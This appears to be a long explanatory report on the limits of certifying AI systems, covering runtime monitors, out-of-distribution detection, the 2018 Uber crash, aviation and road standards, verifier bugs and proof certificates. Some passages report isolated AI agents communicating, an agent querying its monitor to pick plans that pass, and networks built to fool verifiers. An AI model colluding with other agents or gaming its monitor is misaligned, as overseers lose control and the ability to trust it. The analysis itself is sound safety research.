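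Testing the whole cart 1,000 times would have given the same limit. The proof is still useful, because the engineer can test the interlock by itself. Operating it by machine ten times a second could rule out a failure rate above one in a million in about 83 hours, compared with 347 days for ten-second runs of the whole cart. But the engineer has to assume that the interlock works as well in a damp warehouse as on a test bench.

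Assumptions about software can also fail. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

### Proofs and statistics lapse differently

If the warehouse changes its layout so that the cart starts close to the obstacle more often, the proof still holds because it covers every starting distance, however often each occurs. A failure rate estimated from tests may no longer be right. If someone removes the interlock, neither the proof nor the estimate applies.

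When only a few runs fall outside the assumed conditions, both guarantees weaken gradually. If 1% of runs fall outside them, the proof still limits the crash rate to 1%, and a statistical limit of 0.3% rises to about 1.3%.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for a system that keeps changing its own parameters. A program called a gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. One kind of gate accepts a change only if it can prove that the changed system is safe in a fixed list of situations. The other kind is a classifier, which estimates from a few features of the change whether it is safe.

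The proving gate starts from a controller that is safe with some distance to spare, and accepts any change too small to use up that distance. For example, a cart with a top speed of 2 metres a second stays at least 0.75 metres from an obstacle that approaches at up to 0.5 metres a second for four seconds. Changing the cart's top speed by x metres a second alters its distance from the obstacle by at most 4x metres over that time. The gate can therefore accept any top speed within 0.18 metres a second of the original, because 4 × 0.18 is less than 0.75. If the obstacle approaches at 0.9 metres a second instead, even the original cart crashes in the fourth second, so the gate's approval no longer guarantees that carts with the accepted changes are safe.

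Scrivens calculates that if the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones, compared with 500,000 for the proving gate. Scrivens assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart, and that the proving gate accepts half of the safe changes.

Scrivens attributes the gap to the difference between classifying and proving, but the proving gate is also a classifier, whose only feature is the size of the change. The limit doesn't apply to it because no change small enough to pass is unsafe, whereas the calculation assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features available to the gate. The proving gate's advantage comes from information about the controller's safety margin and sensitivity to changes, both of which depend on the environment.

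Scrivens notes that both kinds of guarantee need re-validation if the operating conditions change. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original level on a fixed set of text. All 50 changes tested within the gate's limit were safe. However, Scrivens estimated the model's sensitivity from samples, and acknowledges that the guarantee depends on this estimate being high enough. On their own, 50 safe results rule out only failure rates above 5.8%.

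### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Engineers can have a program check the environment as the system operates. In 2016, Mitsch and Platzer published ModelPlex, a method for building such a program from a verified model. The check is useful because, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a proof about a model implies that a real machine is safe only to the extent that the model describes the machine adequately.

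For the interlocked cart, the model allows the distance to change from d to d′ in one second if some permitted movement of the obstacle, w, accounts for the change. The monitor cannot measure w directly, so theorem-proving software eliminates it in advance. The remaining formula contains only numbers that the cart can measure:

- If d is more than 3, then d − v − 0.5 ≤ d′ ≤ d − v.
- If d is 3 or less, then d′ = d − v.

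The monitor puts the latest measurements into this formula once a second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains that when a check passes, the safety proof covers the new state too, provided that the old state met the conditions of the proof and the model allows the step from the old state to the new one. The check is quick because the theorem proving happens before the cart is in use.

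A monitor can check the controller's action before the cart carries it out. If the network outputs a move of 3 metres when the model allows at most 2, the monitor can block the move and switch control to a simpler program. Engineers used this arrangement, known as Simplex, in the 1990s. ModelPlex adds proofs that the monitors are correct, and its monitors also check the environment. But a monitor can check an obstacle's movement only after it has happened.

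*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) defines a *fallback controller* as one that takes only actions the verified model allows. Switching to the fallback is enough when the network chooses an action outside the model, because the original proof covers everything the fallback does. But if the obstacle moves in a way the model doesn't allow, that proof no longer applies, whichever controller is in charge, and the engineer needs a separate proof that the fallback can cope with such movement.

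### Can the monitor act in time?

Suppose the cart starts 10 metres away and the obstacle approaches at 0.5 metres a second. After three seconds the distance is 2.5 metres and the interlock should stop the obstacle. If it does, the cart halves the distance to 1.25 metres in the fourth second. If it fails, only 0.75 metres are left, and the monitor detects the mismatch at the end of that second.

Stopping, the obvious fallback, delays the crash by only one second because the obstacle keeps coming. The distance falls to 0.25 metres in the fifth second and below zero in the sixth. Without the monitor, the cart would have crashed in the fifth second. To stay clear, the cart has to reverse at 0.5 metres a second or more.

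Whether reversing works depends on when the interlock fails:

| Interlock fails in | Distance at the start of that second (metres) | Distance at the end (metres) | Can reversing prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth second | 2.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The fifth second | 1.25 | 0.125 | Yes |
| The sixth second | 0.625 | Below zero | No, the cart has already crashed |

The monitor is useless from the sixth second on, even though it works perfectly. While the interlock holds, the original proof allows the cart to get arbitrarily close to the obstacle, including to positions from which no fallback could prevent a collision.

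Sensor errors create another problem. At close range the formula requires d′ to equal d − v exactly, so real measurements would almost never pass. If the engineer avoids false alarms by ignoring differences of less than 2 centimetres, the obstacle that creeps forward at one centimetre a second passes every check until the cart crashes.

Keeping the cart farther from the obstacle solves both problems. Suppose the cart moves at min(2, 0.5(d − 1)) metres a second when its distance from the obstacle, d, is more than 1 metre, and stands still otherwise. If it starts more than a metre away and the interlock works, it always stays more than a metre away. If the interlock fails and the obstacle moves 0.5 metres before the monitor detects it, the distance is still more than half a metre, and the cart can back away. The monitor can also trigger the fallback whenever d is 1 or less, so the cart responds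 to the creeping obstacle while it is still almost a metre away.

The redesigned cart can't do any job that requires it to come within a metre of the obstacle. Its safety also depends on new assumptions, including that it can reverse immediately, that there is free space behind it, and that the obstacle never moves faster than 0.5 metres a second, even when the interlock has failed. An obstacle that suddenly moved 1.5 metres could still hit it. These assumptions are weaker than assuming the interlock never fails, but a monitor always has to assume some limit on how quickly a situation can become dangerous.

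### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor like this needs a formula that relates one measurement to the next. Nobody has such a formula for everything a camera might see, so engineers often train a detector to recognise *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs that come from a different source than the training data. When the detector raises an alarm, the system can switch to its fallback.

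A detector that checks one input at a time would miss the failed interlock, because the cart passes through distances of 2.5 and 0.75 metres in normal use. Only the jump from one to the other in a single second is abnormal.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in several settings, a detector trained only on familiar inputs cannot get close to the best possible accuracy, however much data it has. In some of these settings, familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

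A small example shows why overlap causes trouble. Suppose the training data are distances spread evenly between 1 and 10 metres. In use, half the readings come from the same source as the training data and half come from a faulty sensor. The faulty sensor gives readings between 1 and 2 metres in one scenario, and between 9 and 10 metres in another.

The best detector for the first world flags every reading from 1 to 2 metres. It catches every faulty reading and wrongly flags one ninth of the good ones, so it is wrong 5.6% of the time. The best detector for the second world flags every reading from 9 to 10 metres and is wrong equally often. But the training data are the same in both worlds, so training cannot determine which detector is needed. A detector that flags both ranges has an error rate of 11.1% in either world. One that flags only one range has a much higher error rate in one of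 the worlds. Every detector's error rate is at least 5.6 percentage points above the best possible in at least one world, regardless of the amount of training data.

Fang also finds conditions under which learning is possible, and argues that the impossibility theorems do not apply to some practical cases. For example, if a system has finitely many possible inputs, a detector can succeed when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the family of detectors is rich enough.

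Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that some of the negative results depend on a strict definition of learning, which requires one amount of data to be enough in every case. Several problems become learnable if the amount can vary from case to case. This is encouraging, but engineers who don't know which case applies may not know in advance how much data to collect. The result also doesn't change the faulty sensor example.

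The main difficulty for certification is that nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that might be unfamiliar. If the test set contains fog, an engineer can measure how often a detector flags it, but the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag smoke.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing elsewhere.

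The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour, so it was about 23 metres away. Stopping from that speed takes about 26 metres under hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared). Braking immediately would have slowed the car a great deal but might not have stopped it in time. Instead, the software waited one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of false alarms.

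The Volvo had its own, simpler emergency braking system as a fallback, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving so that it and Uber's system would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The human operator, who was the last fallback, was looking at a phone.

The software lacked a safe response that would begin while the car still had more than 100 metres in which to stop. The crash was not simply a failure to notice something unfamiliar, since the software sometimes classified Herzberg as an unidentified object.

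### Stating the operating conditions

Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its *operational design domain*, which corresponds to the environment class in a proof. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the definition from draft United Nations guidance on automated driving as the conditions for which engineers design a particular driving feature. The guidance also covers what the feature should do outside those conditions.

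Developers of road vehicles usually describe the domain through scenarios, such as a car joining a motorway in the rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes that aircraft developers start from the data instead. The cart's domain might then be "distances from 0 to 10 metres and obstacle speeds from 0 to 0.5 metres a second".

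This description leaves out the interlock, which the proof depends on. A developer could test every combination of distance and speed in the list and never discover that the cart is unsafe when the interlock fails, because even a complete test covers only the conditions in the description.

Complete coverage is also difficult to achieve. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage. If a domain has 20 variables and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Simulating each combination once, at a billion a second, would take about 3,200 years.

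EASA distinguishes the domain of the whole operation from that of the component that uses machine learning. It gives developers no further guidance on defining them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a way to define both. The distinction matters for the cart because the interlock belongs to the whole operation, while the network receives only a distance.

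### What aviation and road standards ask for

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This includes robustness tests, checks on the training data and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for and how the operator will detect changes in the data after the system enters service. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which the crash in Tempe illustrates.

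These requirements are not yet final. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It intends the rules to meet the EU's AI Act and maintain current aviation safety levels. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user may not be present.

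Aircraft makers are also waiting for a technical standard on machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner, EUROCAE. In August 2025, the two organizations aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

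The road standards are further along, but they leave much of the decision to the developer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one document to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Instead, it helps developers build an assurance argument for each project. It also covers how to refine the definition of a system's possible inputs and how to re-evaluate the argument while vehicles are in use.

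UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for everything that materially affects safety, including infrastructure and support services outside the vehicle. Under that approach, the cart's safety case would have to cover the interlock even if another company supplied it. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

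| Document | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first AI proposal (NPA 2025-07) | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed, with responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | Published in December 2024, and ISO now plans to revise it |
| UL 4600, third edition | Vehicles without human supervision | Published in 2023 |
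| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging by AI systems | Draft, at the enquiry stage since May 2026 |

### Standards under the EU AI Act

The last two documents in the table support the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the law will take full effect in 2028.

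The Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it matches the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not (the *presumption of conformity*).

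Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2026. The standard concerns a company's procedures for managing quality. Good procedures can make someone more likely to check the interlock, but the legal presumption doesn't establish that the interlock works.

The standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is still a draft. Logs could help investigators find out which assumption failed after an accident, but they can't prevent the first accident.

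The process of writing these standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

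## Can the certifying software itself be trusted?

A company that follows every standard may still rely on a verification program with a bug. Engineers can confirm a reported violation by running the network, but a wrong "safe" verdict can easily go unnoticed.

### A correct proof about the wrong numbers

The proof that the cart never hits a still obstacle uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose the cart's processor rounds 2 − 0.5d down to three decimal places. At 0.125 metres from the obstacle, the exact value is 1.9375 and the processor stores 1.937. The cart then moves 0.063 metres, slightly more than half the distance. A cart that starts 10 metres away is one millimetre from the obstacle after 14 seconds. The exact value is then 1.9995, the processor stores 1.999, and the cart moves one millimetre and hits the obstacle.

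If the processor rounded up instead, the cart would never move more than half the remaining distance and would never crash, even though the network's weights and the proof would be the same.

The result of a sum on a computer can depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 ten times, but 1,004 if it adds the ten small numbers together first. Real processors keep more digits, but the order can still affect their results. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, so the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs in a batch.

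A verifier that is sound for a network's mathematical description can therefore be unsound for the network as it runs. Szász and colleagues showed this by building image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the number format or the order of addition. One classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed the behaviour that depended on the format. The verifiers also missed the hardest case that depended on the order, although that behaviour never appeared in any environment the researchers tried.

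In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two verifiers. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier itself. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, it fooled three of the seven verifiers that completed the test, all of which use numerical optimisation.

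These researchers designed their networks or inputs to deceive a verifier. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so a proof with some margin will probably still hold. Someone who buys a network from a stranger has less reason to be confident. Szász and colleagues prove that simple bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses that network's number format, rounding and order of operations. Engineers must therefore fix all three in advance, which is difficult on hardware that changes the order from run to run.

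Rounding also makes it harder to say which answer is right in the annual verification competition. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so "holds" and "violated" could both count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that answered "holds", so contradictory answers can both earn full points.

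### Planted violations

Some wrong verdicts are due to ordinary programming mistakes. To find such mistakes, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with known violations hidden from the tools. For each violation, they chose an input and trained the network to misclassify it while resisting standard attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every violation that a strong search could find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

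| Tool | Planted violations it wrongly passed as safe | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 of 206 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 of 206 | Networks with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | One tanh network and two transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | It did not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | It did not support the transformers |

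The first two rows are for versions that split neurons into cases. Versions that split the inputs instead made fewer errors, but still made some. The tools returned no verdict on most of the other planted violations.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they used the same library to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the numbers inside it. The library assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when this was not the case. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed it, since they agreed.

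The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect its connection to an outside solver. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every specification in a benchmark of image transformers, and those results also turned out to be unsound.

### Checking the proof instead of the program

Engineers do not have to trust a complicated verifier if it produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce such certificates for "safe" verdicts (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022).

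Their example has two neurons in a row:

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = ReLU(−2p).

Can y be between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1? If the first neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but the limits on the inputs make it at least 1. If the second neuron is off, y is 0, which is too small. In the only remaining case both neurons are on, and all of these conditions must hold:

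- p − x₁ + x₂ = 0
- y + 2p = 0
- x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.25

The certificate for this case consists of two multipliers, −2 for the first equation and 1 for the second. Multiplying and adding the equations gives

y + 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.

But the left side is at least 0.25 + 4 − 2 = 2.25, so it cannot be zero, and this case is impossible.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like this has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Multipliers that pass the check are valid even if the program that found them had bugs.

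The full certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, with a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each contradiction holds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* requires the multipliers to be rational numbers, which a checker can handle without rounding. It also uses certificates to speed up the search. In the example, the first neuron cannot be off, whether the second is on or off, so a verifier that has proved this once can skip every other case in which the first neuron is off.

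Isac and colleagues tested their version of Marabou on the 45 aircraft networks. It returned "safe" for 113 specifications, and the certificates contained more than 1.46 million branch ends. The checker rejected 77 of these branch ends, across 16 specifications. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts on those 16 specifications were correct despite the errors in its proofs.

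Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so the certificates do not cover that step.

Certificates can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink them and explains that the proof tree copies the verifier's search tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always produced short certificates would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

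The checker could have bugs too, but it is small enough for people to examine closely. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) goes further and uses the theorem prover Imandra to prove that the checker's core is sound.

Even a perfect checker would have accepted the proof for the cart that crashes because of rounding, since the proof is correct for real numbers. Most verifiers also don't produce certificates, and the 2026 competition awarded points for "holds" verdicts without requiring certificates.

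### Can a certifier prove that it is reliable?

Anyone who relies on the checker in Imandra has to trust Imandra. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) explains why this kind of dependence never entirely disappears. The theorem applies to any logical system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove its own consistency. A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

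If Imandra's logic is consistent, the theorem prevents Imandra from proving this, but not from proving that a particular checking program is sound. A stronger logic might prove that Imandra's logic is consistent, but people would then have to trust the stronger logic.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related limit using ideas from Gödel's first theorem and the halting problem. They define three properties of an AI system that may answer "don't know":

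- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trusts* it if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. The proof uses the same trick as the obstacle in which a certifier runs on its own description. In the simplest version, the system A always stops and gives the same answer each time. The program G loops forever if A outputs that G always stops, and otherwise stops immediately.

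An accurate A never outputs that, so G stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove it. Panigrahy and Sharan's contribution is to separate accuracy from trust. If A is accurate but nobody knows it, nobody can use this argument to determine whether G stops.

The theorem does not show that humans reason better than machines. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. One could also write a program that stops unless Ann predicts that it will, which would put Ann in A's position. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

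The result extends to safety through a program that enters a harmful state only if the certifier A calls the program harmless. This holds if A always stops and does not enter a harmful state itself. Letting A give probabilities does not solve the problem. If the probabilities it gives are always within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that stops at least 99% of the time and on which A always declines to answer.

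These are worst cases, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The worst case matters more if the system can query its certifier. For example, an AI agent might query its monitoring program to find out whether a plan would pass, then choose its plan accordingly.

### What AI-written proofs change

A reliable checker makes it possible to accept proofs from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

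AI could make proofs about software much cheaper. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, for a program of 8,700 lines.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 places where existing test programs feed data into the libraries, and show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A small program at the core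 of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

Like proofs about neural networks in exact arithmetic, these proofs about ordinary software may not apply to the programs people actually run. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code.

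*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a program on an x86 processor. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during startup.

Deciding what to prove was relatively easy in the Anthropic project, because developers had already written the tests and every program should avoid crashing. But a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would also never crash. To prove that a library does its job, someone has to define the job, and the definition is different for each library.

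Mathematics often avoids this problem. AI agents recently wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof assistant Lean in just under two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and Lean's standard mathematical library already contained it. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved this statement and not a similar one.

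In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that software rarely offers this kind of assurance. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant. Because the proof is about every possible run, a mistake in any of these can invalidate it. A bug report is much easier to assess, because anyone can try to reproduce the bug.

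Two recent cases illustrate the problem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified compression program with large numbers of generated inputs. The tests found a memory error in the software that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proof did not cover. In the second case, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which criticises the company Cryspen's work, reports that the formal specification of Cryspen's encryption library had contained an error since August 2024. Proving that the code matched the specification would have exposed the error, but the developers had told the proof assistant to assume that the two matched. The project's status page nevertheless listed the component as verified.

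An AI system that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept could make such mistakes more common. Suppose someone asks it to prove that the cart is safe, but mistypes the assumptions so that the obstacle's speed is both at most 0.5 and at least 0.6 metres a second. No obstacle can meet both conditions, so the cart is "safe" in every environment the assumptions allow, and the checker will accept a one-line proof.

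Keles adds that the effort that proofs required used to provide some protection. Researchers who spent years on a proof had their reputations at stake, and other experts reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than those experts can review.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the x86 proof supports their view, since its long list of conditions is the part a reader has to examine. They also point out that AI-written formal models are already very good at finding bugs, even when nobody has shown that the rest of the code is correct.

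Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state the property they have proved and every assumption the proof depends on. For the cart, the claim would be that it never hits an obstacle that moves at most 0.5 metres a second and stays still within 3 metres of the cart, provided the processor does not round numbers.

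## How far do these limits reach for general-purpose AI models?

The cart has one job, and its safety claim can be stated in one sentence. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may write code, explain a diagnosis and handle refunds, all with the same weights. How the limits on certification apply to it depends on the system built around it. On its own, a language model takes text as input and produces the next token. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly and gives it access to tools.

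### One run of a model

A deployed language model has a *context window*, a limit on how many tokens it can read at once, and it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. One run is therefore a finite computation. The undecidability theorems for transformers assume unlimited text or unlimited precision, so they do not apply here, and a certifier could in principle try every input.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of the same length.

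| Length of the input | Possible inputs | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | 317 million years |
| 100,000 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁸³ years |

Most of these inputs are gibberish, but a certifier can't skip them, because a string of gibberish might still trigger a harmful answer.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN check whole sets of inputs at once, so a proof may be possible despite a huge number of inputs. But even the small image transformers in the 2026 competition were difficult for these tools, and for a language model it is also unclear which sets to check. A set of similar images can be defined exactly by limiting the change in each pixel to 1/255, but nobody has a comparable formula for all the ways of asking for a refund.

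The question stays decidable even if the model keeps generating text forever and the oldest tokens drop out of its context window. The window can hold only about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts, so there are finitely many states to check.

### An agent with files and tools

An agent that can write files and read them back isn't limited to what fits in its context window. To run any program, the model only has to act as the control unit of a Turing machine, which reads a symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one place. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a machine with 22 rules that can run any program written on its tape. A model that reliably follows those 22 rules could also run any program, given enough storage. An agent that can execute code can run programs directly, so its model doesn't need to follow these rules.

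If AI agents had unlimited storage, no algorithm could decide for every agent whether it is safe. Real storage is finite, so undecidability does not strictly apply to any agent that exists, but a single terabyte has 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states, which is too many to check one by one.

The environment matters more in practice. An agent reads web pages, emails and messages from other agents, and a certifier has at best black-box access to the people and programs that produce them.

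Some agents can still be certified. If the online shop's refund agent has to send every payment through a gateway that blocks any above $500, a proof that the gateway enforces this limit holds no matter what programs the agent runs.

### From "no general procedure" to "no guarantee"

Several recent papers use the limits on certification to argue that nobody can guarantee *alignment*, meaning that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) relies on many of the results described earlier, including the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks and Agarwal's trilemma.

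Großmann's title calls alignment unsolvable, but the theorems support only the weaker conclusion in the text. There, Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results, that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. The theorems rule out a procedure that certifies every system, and certifying the refund gateway does not require one.

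The discussion of filters, programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model, contains a similar jump. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but these models were constructed for the proof. The proof rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but a developer can test a filter on the particular model it will protect. The test results that Großmann cites are more worrying. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that programs for detecting malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context.

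Großmann also objects, on grounds unrelated to computation, that a certificate can become wrong even if the system it covers hasn't changed. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later appears that relies on a closely related interaction, the same help becomes potentially dangerous, and a certificate that the system never assists with anything dangerous would then be wrong. A certificate that the system never pays out more than $500 can't expire in this way, so the objection is a good reason to distrust certificates for broad rules but not for narrow ones.

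In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour. To teach a system a safety rule, however, they need examples that cover the rule in every context, and they cannot produce those examples without that list.

The argument fails at the second step. The cart's rule, that d stays above zero, covers infinitely many situations, and a certifier can check a trained network against it whatever examples the training used. "Avoid harm" can't be written as a one-line rule like this, and Yao's concern about how training can go wrong is reasonable there. Even so, a system might generalise correctly from incomplete examples, although nobody could prove that it had.

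Yao offers five mathematical results as confirmation. One is that checking whether a system is safe is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. This is also a worst-case result, and Yao lists worst-case verification among the paper's assumptions. Yao also concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. The two collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe are counterexamples, although the proof covers only intruders in level flight.

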